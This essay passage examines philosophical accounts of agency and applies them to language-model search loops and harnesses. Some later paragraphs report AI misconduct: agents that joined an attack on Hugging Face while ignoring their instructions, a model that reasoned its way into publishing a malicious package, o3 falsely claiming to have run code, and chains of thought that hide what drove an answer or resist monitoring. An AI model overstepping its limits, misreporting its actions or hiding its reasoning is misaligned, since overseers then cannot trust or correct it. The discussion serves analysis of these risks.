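A model can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these causes. The researchers measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, then checked how fully it used them in a larger task that required gathering information or carrying out a plan. Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect.

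Zhang and colleagues' result looks like the same shortfall in a search loop. The models could recognise a failed search that came from outside, so they had the ability, but they used it less on their own searches. By contrast, a model that never thinks of the right query may lack knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence about how it pursues its goal.

To find out whether a goal inside the model guides what it does, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes with it. Behaviour alone can't show this, and neither can finding information about a goal in the internal activity, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

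van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before it has written any of the second. Suppressing the planned word or inserting another changed the second line. The model had therefore represented an end point in advance and used it to choose the words in between.

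A search may last for hundreds of calls and several compactions, much longer than the single line a rhyme lasts. Van Duijn and colleagues found little evidence about the cognition of models working in tool loops, and hardly any about their internal activity. Repeating the rhyme experiment on a search would mean finding the model's representation of the target, changing it partway through, and checking whether the model then searches for something else.

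### Making oneself and one's goals

Barandiaran and Almendros require much more than effective pursuit of a goal. They belong to a tradition in philosophy and biology that studies minds as part of living, embodied activity, and their model of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It has to meet three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that contains it.
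- Normativity: the system sets its own standards of success and failure. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to survive.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment. A patient whom a nurse is caring for benefits from the nurse's actions but is not performing them.

Their paper first appeared in 2024, before o3, but the version published in 2025 covers reasoning models, tools and ChatGPT agent. They conclude that these additions help only with interactional asymmetry. A plain language model mostly reacts to its prompt, like a ball rolling downhill, while a model in a loop can partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through.

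A fixed retrieval pipeline is like the nurse, since it supplies documents that the model did not search for. In a tool loop, the model's query determines which documents it receives, and these shape its next query. The user still starts the process, and the harness can stop it.

Search has little effect on individuality. Searching does not keep the model running, and people maintain the hardware, the parameters and the harness. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model is not the product of its own activity or even directly affected by it. That is true of a released model, but less so of a model in training. In SearchMaster's self-play, the model learned from its own questions and answers, so its later parameters were partly a product of its earlier activity. However, the developers supplied the reward, the documents and the machines, and the model did nothing to sustain itself.

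Part of their case on normativity is out of date. As evidence that ChatGPT has no standards of its own, they write that language models never "realize" their mistakes unless someone prompts them to. In a tool loop, however, a model often corrects a program after reading an error message, or rewords a query that found nothing, without anyone asking. This weakens their evidence, but the task and the training reward still determine what counts as a mistake, and the model loses nothing if it fails. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise observe that models' actions can't injure or kill them.

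People also act on goals that others give them. A librarian who looks up a date for a reader is surely acting, though she did not choose the question. But Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person's tasks fit into a wider network of interests and plans that rests on preserving who they are. The librarian wants to keep her job or likes helping people, whereas a search model has nothing comparable that explains why it takes on the question.

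It is harder to explain why agency should require self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents on a rival view, which treats the mind as information processing. How well models search doesn't settle which view is right. Experiments can show whether a model corrects its mistakes or persists, but not whether a system must maintain itself for its behaviour to count as action.

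### Goals that grow out of experience

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want an account that covers people and cats but does not rule out machines in advance. They therefore leave out life and consciousness. Agents, on their view, are systems that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair.

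What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its external environment. These three factors shape its actions and goals, which in turn change all three. In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not agents yet, but that combining one with a suitable architecture and modules for using tools might produce an agent.

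A tool loop now supplies much of this within a single trajectory. The context window contains an accessible history, the tools are a repertoire, and the web is an environment. The model also forms smaller goals from what it finds. In the Uranus example, it could form the goal of finding Hanover's river only after learning that Herschel was born there. The model decides when and what to search, and when to stop, within the limits of the harness.

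The loop falls short mainly over longer periods. An ordinary search model keeps nothing from a trajectory after it ends, so the next user's question starts from the same parameters. By contrast, a cat that has learned to enjoy pushing glasses off tables will still do it the next day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's behaviour to reflect what it has experienced as an individual over time, and the search model's behaviour does this only until the search ends. A harness that saves notes between tasks would bring the system closer to their account. The user also still sets the overall goal, although a model may decline it, as one agent did when it refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

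Others doubt that a sharp line separates agents from other systems. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes each system by a profile of goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A search model could then score high on goal-directedness and low on direct impact. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that degrees of agency are useful but want to keep a threshold, because we rely on a machine and check its output, whereas we trust an agent and expect it to know why something is wrong.

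Describing the degree to which a tool loop has each feature of agency is more informative than deciding whether it passes a threshold for being an agent. For example, past experience shapes a search model's behaviour more if the model has saved notes, but this difference does not suggest a natural place to draw a line. Even if a model passed such a threshold, that would not justify removing the checks on it, since people also supervise human agents whose judgment they have reason to doubt.

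### Choice and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the kind of agency moral responsibility requires has two conditions. The agent has to own its actions as commitments, and its thoughts have to be about things in their own right. In his view, a language model's words have only derived meaning, which people gave them, as with the words in a book, and picking a token at random from a distribution is not a choice.

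Keshet is right about random picking, but neither side can base its argument on it. If the software always takes the most probable token, the randomness disappears, yet the loop still decides what to search for in the same way.

Keshet also argues that a model's operation is fully characterised by probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs. Gardner and Baulin similarly suggest that the performance of such systems may be "algorithmic mimicry". Millière and Buckner call this kind of argument the Redescription Fallacy. Describing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication can be true without explaining how it produces a particular answer, just as describing the brain as firing cells doesn't show that people have no plans. Their reply shows that a lack of agency doesn't follow from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that models have commitments.

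The evidence on commitment mostly favours Keshet. Mythos 5 ruled out publishing its malicious package on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published it. People also talk themselves out of their principles, but others can later hold them to what they said. A model that agrees to something in one conversation has no record of it in the next conversation unless someone puts the text back into its context.

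This failure is more relevant to responsibility than to agency in general. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current AI systems have genuine intentionality, but they accept that such systems can pursue specified goals with some independence. They suggest calling a system that does this an "agentic tool" when its objectives and limits still come from the people who design and use it. The term describes a search loop well, but it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well because they knowingly ignored the limits in OpenAI's instructions.

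### What the agent would be

All these accounts assume that there is one thing to test. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt this for systems built on language models. They argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same agent over time, remain recognisable when run again, and not contradict itself. Each condition is in doubt for language models because they keep no record between calls, and their outputs vary randomly and change greatly with small changes in wording. They also receive everything as text, including descriptions of themselves.

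Adding context helps maintain continuity, but Perrier and Bennett argue that the continuity then depends on whoever selects and summarises the text. For example, a model that loses part of its history through compaction may repeat a search it has already done.

Some of this variation matters less than it seems. GRPO depends on different attempts at the same question having different outcomes, so inconsistency between runs is part of how developers train search models. Within a run, the history connects each step to the earlier ones. Whether the system meets the four conditions therefore depends on what one counts as the agent:

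| Candidate | What it retains | When it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters | Knowledge and habits from training | Only with further training | They do nothing until software runs them |
| One trajectory | The question, reasoning and results | With every call | It ends with the answer, and compaction removes parts of it |
| Model plus harness | All of this, plus any saved notes and files | With every call, and when a developer edits the harness | Developers wrote many of its rules |
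| The training process | The reward and successive versions of the model | After each batch of attempts | It includes people and software that a user never meets |

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that no fact about the system alone can settle such questions. They start from four properties: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting to inputs. Whether a system has each property depends on a choice the observer makes, and together these choices form a reference frame. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

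For example, whether a tool loop with a frozen policy adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. The policy always assigns the same probabilities to the same history, so it doesn't adapt if only a change in that rule counts, but it adapts with every search result if any change in output counts. The disagreement over Kenton and colleagues' test within a trajectory depends on the same choice. They acknowledge a similar dependence in their method, which finds agents only relative to the variables that a researcher chooses to include.

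The number of agents also depends on what counts as one. The figure of about 700 attackers in the Hugging Face case treats each attempt as an agent. If the parameters are the agent, there were at most two, because OpenAI was testing two models. In that case, a single agent both joined an attack and refused to join it, which would be a severe failure of Perrier and Bennett's consistency condition. If each trajectory is a separate agent, the refusal is an ordinary disagreement between agents.

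Treating a group of copies as the agent sometimes predicts behaviour better than treating each trajectory as a separate agent. Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help others. That is strange if each trajectory was pursuing its own success, but makes sense if the goal belonged to the group. OpenAI had trained one of the models to work with other agents, which may have led to this behaviour.

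The choice of frame is less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say once someone has a question in mind. Explaining why a model sent a particular query requires the trajectory that led to it, while explaining why it searches too much across thousands of questions requires the parameters. A company that wants to prevent harm has to consider the model together with its harness, because changing the permissions can stop an action that the parameters alone would allow. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, but they name predictive power as one possible standard. They have not yet formally proved that agency depends on a frame.

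The model and harness can also form a unit in a stronger sense. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a harness's saved notes with a notebook that a forgetful person always consults. On the philosophical view that thinking can extend beyond the brain, such a notebook is part of the person's memory. Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar comparison to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But that character writes his own notes for his own purposes, while a developer usually decides what a harness saves.

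### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

A reasoning model may write "I should check this" before it searches. A person who wrote that would normally be expressing an intention. Freire and colleagues warn of "linguistic pareidolia", in which fluent language leads people to see a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds.

First-person wording is weak evidence of agency on its own. The harness in Search-R1 inserts a sentence about rethinking into the transcript, and a reader could easily mistake it for the model's own resolution. Models have also learned from much human text in which such sentences come before a check.

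The sentence can still influence what the model does next, because it becomes part of the input. MiniMax's M2 searched less successfully without its earlier reasoning, and Zhu, Zhu and colleagues' small model almost always acted on the prewritten sentence it had chosen, although training had rewarded that match. To measure the influence of a particular sentence $s$, researchers could delete it from the history $h$, run the model many times from that point and calculate

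$$\Delta = P(\text{search} \mid h, s) - P(\text{search} \mid h)$$

If the model searches 90% of the time with the sentence and 88% without it, the sentence makes almost no difference, and something else mostly determines whether the model searches. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the sentence has a large effect. Even then, $\Delta$ measures only what the sentence causes. A line that the harness inserted could have the same effect without being the model's intention.

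A chain of thought may also leave out what drove the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rhyming experiment shows a milder version of this omission, since Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme without writing anything about the plan.

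Models also report actions they never took. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway and defended the claim when questioned. It once said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that one cause might be the removal of earlier reasoning from the conversation, which would leave the model no record of how it reached its answer. A model's statement that it checked something is reliable only if the harness has a record of the call.

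That record makes a tool loop easier to study than a chain of thought alone. If a model writes "I should check this" and then searches, rewords the query when the first one fails, and changes its answer when the evidence goes against it, the model behaves as it would if it intended to check. It does not behave that way if it writes the same sentence but answers at once, or if it searches but keeps its answer regardless of the results. Claude Opus 4.7's continued attack shows how far a model's actions can differ from its written reasoning.

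These gaps matter because developers rely on written reasoning to notice when a model is about to do something harmful. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have to infer a model's aims more from its tool calls, and a harmful call may have taken effect before anyone reads the log.
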